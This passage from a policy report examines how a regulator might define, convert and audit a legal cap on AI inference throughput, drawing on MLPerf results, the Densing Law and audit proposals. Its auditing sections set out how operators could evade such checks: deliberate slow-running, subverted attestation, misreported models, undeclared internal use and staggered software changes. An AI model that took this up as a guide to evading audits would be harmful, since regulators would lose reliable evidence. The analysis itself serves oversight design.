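Even with every condition fixed, the measured figure keeps rising on hardware that nobody has touched. The clearest case is NVIDIA's GB300 rack between September 2025 and April 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page states that its throughput rose by up to 2.7 times in one round "through software optimizations alone". *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* gives the figures from the company's table for DeepSeek-R1:

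| Scenario | Tokens per second per chip, v5.1 | Tokens per second per chip, v6.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.8 times |
| Offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.7 times |

Both sets of results come from the closed division, so the model and the accuracy floor were the same in each. The gain was much larger under a latency limit than without one, so a regulator can't use a single percentage to correct for better software at every operating point.

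NVIDIA credits software with the whole gain, but the company has an interest in showing that its racks improve after purchase. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that each chipmaker presents its results from this round to highlight its own strengths. The GB300 was also new in 2025, and engineers usually find the largest improvements early in a chip's life. Still, HardverFokusz.hu reports a further improvement of up to 1.6 times from NVIDIA's software between April and September 2026, and Hardwareluxx reports up to 36% for Intel's systems over the same period. These are best cases from particular tests, so multiplying them together would overstate the trend.

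Software can affect throughput more than a generation of hardware does. Red Hat, which sells serving software, says its best entry with NVIDIA's B200 on Qwen3-VL beat the top entry with the newer B300 by 50% in the server scenario. Ranking the two chips by that test alone would put the older one first.

### What the specification would have to contain

The table lists what a regulator would have to specify to give "tokens per second of the reference model" a definite meaning. It is an illustration based on what the benchmarks above have had to specify.

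| Condition | What the rule has to state | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files of an open model, with a checksum to identify them | Two parties test slightly different models |
| Tokeniser | The exact program that splits text into tokens | The same text counts as more or fewer tokens |
| Number format | The formats for weights and cache, and an accuracy floor | Operators disagree over whether 4-bit results count |
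| Lengths | Input and output length, and how much of the input the cache may already hold | The total varies by a factor of a hundred |
| Counting | Output tokens only, or input as well | Agent workloads inflate the figure |
| Latency | Longest wait for the first token, lowest speed after that, and the share of requests that must meet both | A system gets a high total by making every user wait |
| Installation | How many chips serve one copy of the model, and how many the test includes | Grouping alone changes the figure per chip |
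| Optimisations | Whether speculative decoding is allowed, and with which draft model | A better draft model raises the figure |
| Software | A fixed version, or the fastest known | The figure drifts |

The weights have to be open because inspectors, operators and foreign governments all need to run the same files, possibly for years after the developer has moved on to other models. MLPerf's use of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B shows that suitable models exist. The choice of model also affects how machines rank. Zhao and Liu show that different designs of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, need very different amounts of memory per conversation. A reference model that needs a lot of memory per conversation would favor chips with plenty of it.

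The accuracy floor needs a test precise enough to enforce it. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 commercial services that run open models scored measurably below the company's own installation of the same models. Possible reasons include shorter number formats, limits on answer length and bugs. The name of the model a service offers therefore doesn't guarantee its quality. The combined score had a margin of error of about 4.3 points either way, even after the company raised the number of repeats in one of its three tests from 10 to 25. If a rule required 99% of the original score on that index, distinguishing a small breach from noise would take many more repeats.

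Speculative decoding is the optimisation that is hardest to decide whether to allow. MLCommons (2026) announced a DeepSeek-R1 interactive test that permits it in version 6.0, and version 6.1 allowed it in some interactive tests. Operators commonly use it, so a test that banned it would understate what their machines can do. But the gain depends on how often the small draft model correctly predicts the reference model's output, which varies with the text, and anyone can train a better draft model. If the rule permits speculative decoding, it has to fix the draft model and the test text as well as the reference model.

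Throughput per chip can rise or fall as the installation grows. In the 70-billion-parameter example, two chips together did far better than two apart. But in MLPerf's April round, NVIDIA's 288-chip system reached only about 5,400 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, a third less than the best rack-level result of 8,064.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports one of its results in roughly the form a regulator would need. Its system delivered 441,740 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 while handling 16,384 requests at once, an average of about 27 tokens per second for each request. The first token arrived within 5.77 seconds for 95% of requests. Anyone with the same hardware and software could try to repeat that measurement, but the total alone would be of little use to them.

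### A frozen software stack or the best known one

The last entry in the table is a policy choice. Suppose the limit is 10 million tokens per second of DeepSeek-R1, under MLPerf's server conditions. With the software of September 2025, a GB300 rack of 72 chips counts as about 209,000 tokens per second, so an operator may own 47 racks. If the law keeps using that software for the measurement, the operator can still own 47 racks in April 2026, when they can produce about 27 million tokens per second. If the law uses the best known software instead, each rack then counts as about 581,000 tokens per second, and the operator has to switch off 30 of its 47 racks even though it has added no hardware.

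A frozen stack gives operators certainty and makes old and new measurements comparable. But it turns the capacity index into a measure of hardware alone. The index is still better than raw FLOP/s because it accounts for memory, but it leaves out software improvements, one of the three causes of progress that MLCommons named. Serving software from 2025 also generally won't run well on a chip released in 2026, and may not run at all. Someone would have to adapt it and decide each time which changes merely make the software work and which make it faster.

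Using the best known software stack keeps the index close to what the machines can do, which is presumably what the regulator wants to limit. But the regulator may not know which stack is best. Public results depend on who chose to submit them, as the B200's win over the B300 suggests, and a large AI company may have private software that outperforms anything published. Operators asked to tune their own test runs would have a reason not to try very hard. If the regulator instead used the best public result for each chip, a small operator without skilled engineers would be held responsible for output it can't achieve.

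The output index requires fewer decisions because the standard installation's software has to stay frozen anyway. The installation never has to include a new chip, so nobody has to adapt its old software, but someone has to keep the old machines running.

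## How would another model's work be converted into reference-model units?

Operators mainly run models other than the reference model. To count that work under an output limit, a regulator would need a conversion factor, which is the number of hours of reference-model work equal to one hour of another model's work on the same machines. The closest published method, from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, converts a model's test score into the size of reference model that would get the same score.

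### From a test score to an equivalent size

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare models by a ratio they call capability density:

density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual number of parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

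The method needs a whole family of reference models, because it has to predict scores at sizes that nobody has trained. Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, from about 5 million to 830 million parameters, on the text collection behind an existing model called MiniCPM-3. They gave each model several amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and measured its loss on benchmark questions. Loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. They then fitted this equation:

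L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text.

The next step links loss to benchmark scores. The six small models mostly score no better than guessing, so Xiao and colleagues used well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 series and fitted an S-shaped curve:

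S = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

S is the score, and c, γ, l and d are again constants. The curve flattens at high loss, near the score for guessing, and at low loss, near the maximum score. Xiao and colleagues fitted it to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that it also predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

To find a new model's effective size, they run both equations backwards. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives a size, with the training text fixed at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

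L̂ = l − (1/γ)·ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

Dividing N̂ by the model's actual number of parameters gives its density.

To illustrate the inversion with invented constants, suppose that, with the training text fixed, the loss L is 0.4·N^(−0.5) + 0.2, where N is in billions, and the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10(L − 0.4))).

| Score | Loss that gives this score | Effective size |
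|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 4 billion |
| 73% | 0.30 | 16 billion |
| 80% | 0.26 | 42 billion |
| 85% | 0.23 | 227 billion |
| 90% | 0.18 | None |

Near the top of the curve, small differences in score correspond to very large differences in effective size. If a model scores 80% on a test with an error of five points either way, its effective size could be anywhere between 20 billion and 227 billion. A score of 90% has no equivalent, because even an infinitely large reference model trained on that much text would have a loss of 0.2.

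### The doubling time

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open models released from February 2023 onwards. They used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, and tested only base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density at any date followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

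ln(highest density) = A·t + B

With t in days, A came to about 0.0073, so the highest density doubled about every 95 days, or 3.1 months. Xiao and colleagues' headline figure of 3.3 months corresponds to A rounded to 0.007. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Small differences between these estimates compound, so density grows about 14-fold a year if it doubles every 95 days and 11-fold if every 3.5 months.

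Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores. The trend also describes only the densest model at each date. Many models are far below the line, so a regulator couldn't apply it to an operator's model without testing that model. Llama-3.1-405B was among the most capable open models of its time but didn't have the highest density. Most of the smaller models that developers made by pruning a larger one (removing parts of it) or distilling it (training the small model on its outputs) were less dense than the original.

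### Why equivalent size is not equivalent throughput

A model with a density of 4 needs a quarter of the reference model's parameters to get the same score, but it doesn't necessarily complete four times as many tasks per hour.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to speed. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 100 billion parameters, uses 10 billion of them for each token, and scores as well as a 50-billion-parameter reference model. Its density is 0.5 if the regulator counts all the parameters and 5 if it counts only the active ones. The active parameters determine most of the arithmetic per token, but the machine needs enough memory to hold all 100 billion.

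Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, criticise capability density on these grounds and add that it ignores the tokeniser. A tokeniser that fits more text into each token lets a model read and write the same document in fewer steps. They propose a measure that replaces parameters with FLOP per token, which they calculate from each model's architecture, and replaces benchmark scores with text compression. A model that predicts the next token well can store a text in fewer bits. Their measure is:

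information capacity = (bits saved per token + offset) ÷ log₂(FLOP per token)

Information capacity is useful for ranking models, and Yuan and colleagues calculate it for 56 of them, but it can't serve as a conversion factor because a model with twice the information capacity doesn't do twice the work. The denominator is a logarithm, so doubling the FLOP per token adds only 1 to it, and Yuan and colleagues chose the offset so that small and large models from the same series would score about the same.

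The number of tokens per answer matters too. If a model with a density of 4 runs four times as fast per token but writes three times as many tokens per answer, it completes only a third more tasks per hour than the reference model. If it writes five times as many, it completes fewer. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that parameter count doesn't reflect this and suggest that later work use the ratio of effective to actual inference FLOP. That ratio would account for long answers, but not for memory's limits on speed.

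Price data also show that density and serving cost change at different rates. Xiao and colleagues find that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. The price halved about every 2.6 months, faster than density doubled. They attribute the difference to better serving systems, although prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

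### Comparing completed tasks

The regulator could skip parameters altogether and compare finished tasks, as the output index does. For two models on identical machines, held to the same quality:

conversion factor = tasks per hour with the other model ÷ tasks per hour with the reference model

This covers architecture, tokeniser and answer length, because all three affect how soon a task is finished, but the factor differs between types of task. The numbers below are invented.

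| | Reference model | Model A | Factor for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks per hour | 20 | 160 | 8 |
| Short questions per hour | 400 | 800 | 2 |

To get a single factor for Model A, the regulator has to decide how to weight each type of task and how to average the two ratios. Three kinds of average are plausible.

| Weight on programming | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
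|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The same two measurements give conversion factors from 2.4 to 6.8. Under a fixed limit, an operator could run almost three times as many machines with the lowest factor as with the highest.

The arithmetic and harmonic means apply to different situations. If Model A spends half of each hour on programming and half on questions, it produces in an hour what the reference model would produce in five, which is the arithmetic mean. If the operator has a fixed amount of work on which the reference model would spend equal time on each type, Model A finishes it 3.2 times as fast, which is the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is lower because Model A finishes the programming quickly and spends most of its time on the questions.

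With the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ratios, when the weights are equal), the comparison between two models doesn't depend on which model the regulator chose as the reference, although the result doesn't describe either workload. Suppose Model B has the opposite strengths to Model A, with a factor of 2 on programming and 8 on questions. The arithmetic mean gives both models a factor of 5. But if the regulator compares them with each other, Model B's ratios to Model A are 0.25 and 4, which average 2.1, and Model A's ratios to Model B also average 2.1, so each appears to be more than twice as productive as the other. The geometric mean gives 1 in both directions.

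Real models have opposite strengths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports September 2026 index scores in which GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These scores measure ability rather than speed, but which model ranked higher would depend on whether the task suite consisted mostly of programming or mostly of mathematics.

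A regulator could base the weights on which tasks it considers most dangerous or on what customers request, though weights based on requests would have to change with demand. Either way, an average misstates the work of an operator that specialises. If Model A has an overall factor of 4 and its operator uses it only for programming, the operator does twice as much work as the regulator counts. Separate factors for each type of task would solve that, but operators would have to report how much machine time they spend on each type, and an inspector would need a way to check what customers had asked for.

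### Why one factor does not fit all tasks

The choice of weights matters more if models improve at different rates on different kinds of task, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) presents evidence that they do. Li distinguishes skills from facts. Developers can find ways to fit the same reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to use parameters to store that fact.

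To test this, Li assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about the founding years of institutions or the specialities of computer scientists. Li removed 89 questions with ambiguous names and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview mark the answers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores.

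Li then took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted an equation with a term for the release date:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁·log₁₀(parameters) + β₂·(months since January 2024)

The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain for a model of fixed size. If factual capacity per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, β₂ would equal β₁·log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li's estimate is 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Slow progress remains possible, but the top of the interval is about a quarter of the predicted rate.

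Li made the same comparison using scores developers had published on four other tests. The table gives the monthly gain at a fixed model size. The figure for Li's own questions comes from the set of 93 models.

| Test | Content | Open models | Gain per month, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions, mostly reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, harder version | 25 | 0.82 |
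| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Factual recall | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 10 | 0.03 |

A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, and there are only ten models, so the order of the tests is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. That order matches what the distinction between skills and facts predicts.

At these rates, the conversion factors for different tasks would quickly diverge. If size is used as a rough stand-in for speed, a year of progress at the 3.5-month doubling time would raise the factor for reasoning tasks about 11-fold, while Li's estimate implies a rise of about 27% for factual recall. An average factor from a suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task would not be accurate for either kind.

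Li's finding restricts the Densing Law to some kinds of task. Li calls this a falsification, which overstates the result, because Li still accepts the law for reasoning. Li also built the test to isolate facts that models can't deduce, and dropped questions that a smaller comparison model had answered correctly and a larger one hadn't. That selection favors a close link between size and score. Models that decline to answer get no credit, and Li suspects that this explains why successive Claude Opus models scored lower. The questions also test what models remember. A small model with a search engine could look up many of the answers, so a regulator's factor for factual tasks would depend heavily on whether the suite allowed searching.

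### Trading speed for quality

Even on one type of task, a model's conversion factor depends on the required quality, because operators can trade speed for better answers by having the model reason longer or try repeatedly. The example below is invented.

| Required success rate | Reference model, tasks per hour | New model, tasks per hour | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100, with one attempt each | 1,000, with brief reasoning | 10 |
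| 75% | 10, with ten attempts each | 300, with longer reasoning | 30 |
| 85% | 0 at any number of attempts | 50, with very long reasoning | Undefined |

The regulator would therefore have to state the required success rate and test each model at the fastest setting that reaches it. A low requirement makes the new model look only moderately more productive, while a high one makes the gap much larger or impossible to express.

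Ord suggests, as an example of how far extra inference can make up for less training, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. His rule of thumb gives about 10^26.8. The studies behind the rule imply anything from 10^26 to 10^28, a hundredfold range.

Ord's comparison is with training compute, so it doesn't translate directly into model size or throughput. A standard approximation, that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, allows a rough conversion. If a developer increases parameters and training tokens in the same proportion, a model with about 600 times the training compute has about 25 times the parameters and needs about 25 times the computation per token. The smaller model needs 10,000 times its usual computation to match the larger one, so it finishes about one task in the time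 the larger model finishes 400. An output limit would therefore count very little work from the smaller model, even though its answers were as good.

The exchange rate also varies by task. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks that take people a long time and those where software can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. It helps much less on questions that people answer intuitively. For factual recall, the benefit in Li's data is uneven. Among 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning version did better in 18, and the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. On Li's scale, that is equivalent to using a model about 40% larger. The largest gain, 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, is equivalent to using a model about 12 times the size, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points. The benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions, presumably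 because reasoning can only help a model retrieve facts it has stored.

### Tasks the reference model never solves

When the reference model completes no tasks of some type, the conversion factor has a zero in its denominator. A real case comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof. Each attempt was limited to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

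Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on 1 September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the reference model, Astra's factor for these tasks would be 2 divided by 0, which is undefined. If Astra were the reference, the other models would have a factor of 0, which causes less trouble. Choosing a very capable reference model therefore postpones the difficulty, but later models will presumably solve problems that Astra can't. Astra is also ineligible because the reference model's weights have to be open.

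A score of zero doesn't establish that a model can't do the task. A model that solves such problems 1% of the time has about an even chance of solving none in 68 attempts. If another model solves 3%, the true ratio between the two is about 3, but a score of zero would make the measured ratio undefined. The regulator could repeat the test, but this would be expensive. In further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, Adamczewski and Bloom got solutions to three more problems, two of which it solved in only one of three attempts. They also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, all of which failed. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computation, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

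The time for a single task also varied widely across the repeated attempts. Astra solved problem 74 on all six attempts, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271 and the time from 5 to 19 hours. If a regulator calculated a factor from one attempt at such a problem, chance alone could change the result almost fourfold.

The budget also affects the count. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's attempts could therefore cost well over the $300 limit, and it solved a third problem at an actual cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that solution from the score because it was over the limit. A legal test would do better to set the budget in machine time, since an operator can change its prices.

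Some zeros may come from the requirement to write proofs in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. An OpenAI model's proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the Lean library didn't yet contain. A model might find a valid argument for one of the 68 problems but run out of budget before writing it in Lean.

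The set of unsolved problems also changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Future models may train on the published solutions and reproduce them with little compute, while a frozen reference model can't learn them. The measured gap would then grow even if the new models were no better at mathematics. Epoch AI can correct for this by excluding problems solved before a model's training cutoff, but each correction leaves fewer problems to test with.

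### Exclude, cap or set a ceiling

The simplest rule is to exclude any task the reference model can't do. Model A from the earlier example would keep its factor of 4 (the geometric mean with equal weights) even if it began to prove new theorems. An hour spent on theorems would use as much of the operator's allowance as an hour spent on short questions. This rule keeps the factor well defined but leaves out the work that only newer models can do, which may be the work that worries the regulator most.

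The regulator could instead include those tasks and cap the ratio. Suppose it adds research problems to the suite as a third, equally weighted type of task, and Model A solves some while the reference model solves none.

| Treatment of research problems | Model A's factor, geometric mean | Model A's factor, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Ratio capped at 100 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
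| Ratio capped at 1,000 | 25.2 | 336.7 |

The cap affects these factors more than anything the regulator measured. It also makes the factor jump when Model A solves its first research problem. While neither model solves any, the regulator has no ratio to include and the factor is 4. Once Model A solves one, the factor rises to 11.7 with a cap of 100, and the operator has to switch off about two-thirds of its machines.

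Testing could provide some evidence for the cap. If the reference model fails 300 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 1%. A new model that succeeds half the time, at the same cost per attempt, then has a ratio of at least 50. But this minimum depends on the amount of testing, and for the same two models it would rise to 500 after 3,000 failures.

A separate capability ceiling would need no conversion ratio. The law could require a licence for any system that solves more than a set number of listed tasks within a set amount of machine time. This ceiling would also apply to an operator that needs only one answer. It would have to specify the budget, since Astra solved two problems at $300 each and five with more money and more attempts. It would also require repeated tests, because a system with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem would usually fail a single attempt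 and appear to be below the ceiling.

Choosing the tasks would be the hardest part. Erdős problems are convenient because Lean can check the answers, but solving them isn't dangerous, and Epoch AI cautions that they don't represent even mathematics as a whole. A regulator concerned about weapons or cyberattacks would need tasks in those fields, where checking an answer may be difficult or dangerous. Still, a ceiling combined with exclusion has a clearer basis than a capped ratio. The conversion factor would cover work that both models can do, and the regulator would set the ceiling by deciding directly which abilities should require a licence.

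## How would an auditor check a declared figure?

No regulator has audited a limit of this kind, so the following procedure is an illustration. It combines methods that benchmark organisers use with methods that researchers have proposed for other AI rules. The operator first declares its machines and models. The auditor runs the reference workload on a sample of the machines, then tests the operator's own system on previously unseen tasks and compares both results with the operator's usage records. The declared figure remains valid until the operator makes a change that requires a new test.

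| Step | Capacity index | Output index | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Machines, and how they are grouped | Machines, models, serving software and settings | Inventories and purchase records; entry to the buildings |
| Reference workload on sampled machines | Supplies the figure | Optional check on the hardware | Control of some machines for a few hours |
| Undisclosed tasks on the deployed system | Not needed | Supplies the figure | Use of every model at full speed, including internal ones |
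| Reconciliation with usage records | Machine records only | Machine hours, tasks and tokens for each model | Logs, bills and staff interviews |
| Events that require a new test | New machines or faster serving software | The same, plus new models, settings or agent software | Prompt notice of changes |

### Checking the declaration

The auditor must first check that the list of machines is complete, because an unlisted machine adds nothing to either index. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method that governments could use immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Inspectors could instead verify a chip's location remotely, for example by timing its messages to servers around the world. That would spare operators the visits,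 but anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can increasingly work together on one training run. Inference is even easier to spread out, since separate copies of a model can serve different users without exchanging data. An inspector who visited only the largest buildings could therefore miss a substantial part of an operator's output.

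### Testing the machines

To check the capacity index, the auditor runs its own copy of the reference model on the operator's machines at the operating point that the law specifies, so the operator's own models can stay private. The auditor has to choose which machines to test, but can test fairly few. If 5% of an operator's installations are faster than it declared, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. These probabilities hardly change with the size of the operator, so sampling is proportionately less of a burden for a large company than for a small one.

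### Testing the deployed system

Checking the output index requires testing the models the operator actually uses, with their normal settings and any software that lets them act as agents. Testing everything at full load would interrupt the service, so the auditor would probably take a few installations offline, load them fully and multiply the result.

The tasks must be new to the operator, and the auditor needs enough of them. Suppose a system solves 70% of the tasks it attempts. With 100 tasks, chance alone gives the measured success rate a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, or 6.5% of its value. With 400 tasks, the error halves. The same relative error carries over to the number of correctly completed tasks per hour.

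The auditor also has to know that the tested system is the one the operator normally runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved. If the system runs there both during the test and in normal use, the auditor can confirm that its code and weights are the same without seeing them. They caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

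### Models used only inside the company

A company's internal use of a model counts toward the output index as much as any other use, but an auditor who tested only the public service would miss it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits of leading AI developers should cover internal deployment, because a model can cause harm without reaching customers. They would give auditors secure access to non-public information such as governance records, staff interviews and the way a company allocates its computing power. Allocation records would be particularly useful, since they should show a large internal model even if the declaration left it out.

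They propose four levels of assurance. The first, which they describe as the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements. An auditor can rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A throughput audit answers a narrower question than the safety audits they have in mind, so parts of it might reach a high level sooner. For example, counting chips depends less on the company's honesty than listing its internal models does.

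### Reconciling the usage records

An auditor can check usage records for work that the operator didn't declare. In an invented example, an operator has 100 identical installations, which gives it 72,000 installation-hours in a 30-day month.

| Use | Installation-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45,000 |
| Declared internal work | 12,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 9,000 |
| Unexplained | 6,000 |
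| Total | 72,000 |

The unexplained hours are about 8% of the total. They could come from eight installations running an undeclared model all month, or from all 100 running it for 60 hours. The monthly total would be the same in both cases, so an auditor checking a limit on the rate of work needs hourly records.

Scher and Thiergart describe a similar accounting method for limits on training. The data centre records what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. For inference, the verifier could re-run a sample of logged requests on the declared model and compare the answers and running times. Many systems generate text partly at random, so the log would have to include the random seeds or the verifier would have to accept approximate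 matches.

Logs that only the operator keeps are weak evidence. When a company rents its machines, the cloud provider's bills give the auditor a second record of machine hours. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud providers to act as record-keepers and verifiers, but notes that inference is harder to track than training because it consists of a huge number of small requests. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't. An auditor can avoid much of that problem by collecting only the time, model, token count and machine for each request, but it would need the text of any request it wanted to re-run.

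Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work for many kinds of claim. Employees would probably know about a large internal model that was missing from the logs.

### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. They would have auditors combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

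Under an output limit, major changes could include a new model, a new version of the serving software or a higher reasoning setting. Annual tests would be too infrequent, given that NVIDIA's software alone nearly tripled one rack's throughput in the seven months to April 2026. But operators may adjust their software every day, and a full audit after each adjustment would be impractical. The rule could require a new test once the changes since the last test had together raised throughput by, say, 5%. If the rule counted each change separately, an operator could make ten changes of 4% each and raise its output by almost half without triggering a test.

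### How MLPerf checks its results

MLPerf has the most developed public procedure for checking throughput claims. Entrants run compliance tests themselves and submit the logs. In a May 2024 version of its submission rules, MLPerf required three tests for the image-recognition model ResNet-50. TEST01 checks that the answers given during the speed run match those from the accuracy run. TEST04 compares speed on repeated and non-repeated inputs, since a system that stores its answers would be faster on the repeats. TEST05 changes the random seed that determines the test traffic. For Llama 2 70B, entrants had to run only TEST06, which checks the tokens in the model's answers, and for two other generative models they didn't have to run any.

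MLPerf also bans benchmark detection, in which a system recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in normal use. The ban covers optimisations that exploit the test data or the fixed number of questions. MLCommons supplies a program that checks entrants' files before they upload them, but no program can enforce the whole ban, because a reviewer may have to read the code to see why it is fast.

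The rules therefore require source code "sufficient to reproduce the results" and exact identification of any other software used. Other people must be able to obtain that software if the system is classed as available, but entrants with previews and research systems may use a private program and supply only its checksum. An AI company under a cap would probably want the same exemption for its private serving software. An auditor can't reproduce a result from a checksum, so they would have to run the program on the company's premises.

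In MLPerf, competitors do most of the reviewing. Each entrant must review at least one other submission, and any objection must identify the lines of code and the rule at issue. The committee that rules on objections includes a representative of every entrant. The rules explicitly rely on a "balance of interests" rather than on avoiding conflicts of interest. A regulator could copy part of this process, since rival AI companies know the tricks and would want to expose them. But the competitors would see one another's code, and they might all prefer lenient rules.

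The submission schedule also includes a date for audit results. MLCommons' separate rules for inference have provided for up to two audits in each round, one of a randomly chosen submission and an optional one of a submission the committee selects. Under those rules, a result is valid only if it can be replicated to within 5% in five attempts. Two audits may be enough for a voluntary contest with a few dozen entrants, but a regulator enforcing a legal limit would presumably audit every operator near the limit and a random selection of the rest.

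MLPerf's experience suggests that even honest operators would make many mistakes. In the first inference round, in 2019, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf published 166 of the results. Some entrants had missed the accuracy or latency requirements, and others had misread the rules. Automated checks caught many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to review the submissions by hand.

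MLPerf's committee may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2%, on the understanding that the entrant will correct it next time. If someone finds a problem after publication and fixing it would reduce performance by more than 5%, MLPerf marks the result as non-compliant.

MLPerf's tests are all designed to catch systems that appear faster than they are, because entrants want high scores. An operator under a cap wants a low score, and none of the tests would detect a system deliberately running slowly.

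### Ansari's readiness ratings

Ansari's taxonomy shows how much of the necessary metering already exists. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference on a four-point scale, from those with a commercial version in use to those that exist only as academic ideas. Fifteen have a commercial basis, including token accounting and rate limiting, which the major providers already use.

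A top rating means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology, which may still not give a regulator reliable evidence. A provider counts tokens mainly to bill its customers, so the count could cover every paid request accurately and still leave out the company's unbilled internal use. The provider also sets its customers' rate limits and can change them.

Ansari then considers four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers, users, and people who modify a model) at three levels of capability. The readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, but under an inference cap, the deployer is the party the regulator is trying to check. Ansari's list of ways a deployer could cheat includes subverting attestation (technical proof of what code is running) and lying about which model is in use. Either would also undermine a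 report on a model's capabilities, because the report could describe a different model from the one in use.

No mechanism in the taxonomy is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a powerful state. This matters most for an international limit, where each government would suspect the others of helping their own companies cheat. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because it can enter buildings, question employees and punish false statements.

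Ansari assigned the ratings, which involve some judgement. A second rater independently repeated seven of the twenty, matching five exactly and rating the other two one step more cautiously. The evidence comes from four vendors, so the ratings apply less well to companies that run open models on their own machines.

### How large the error can be

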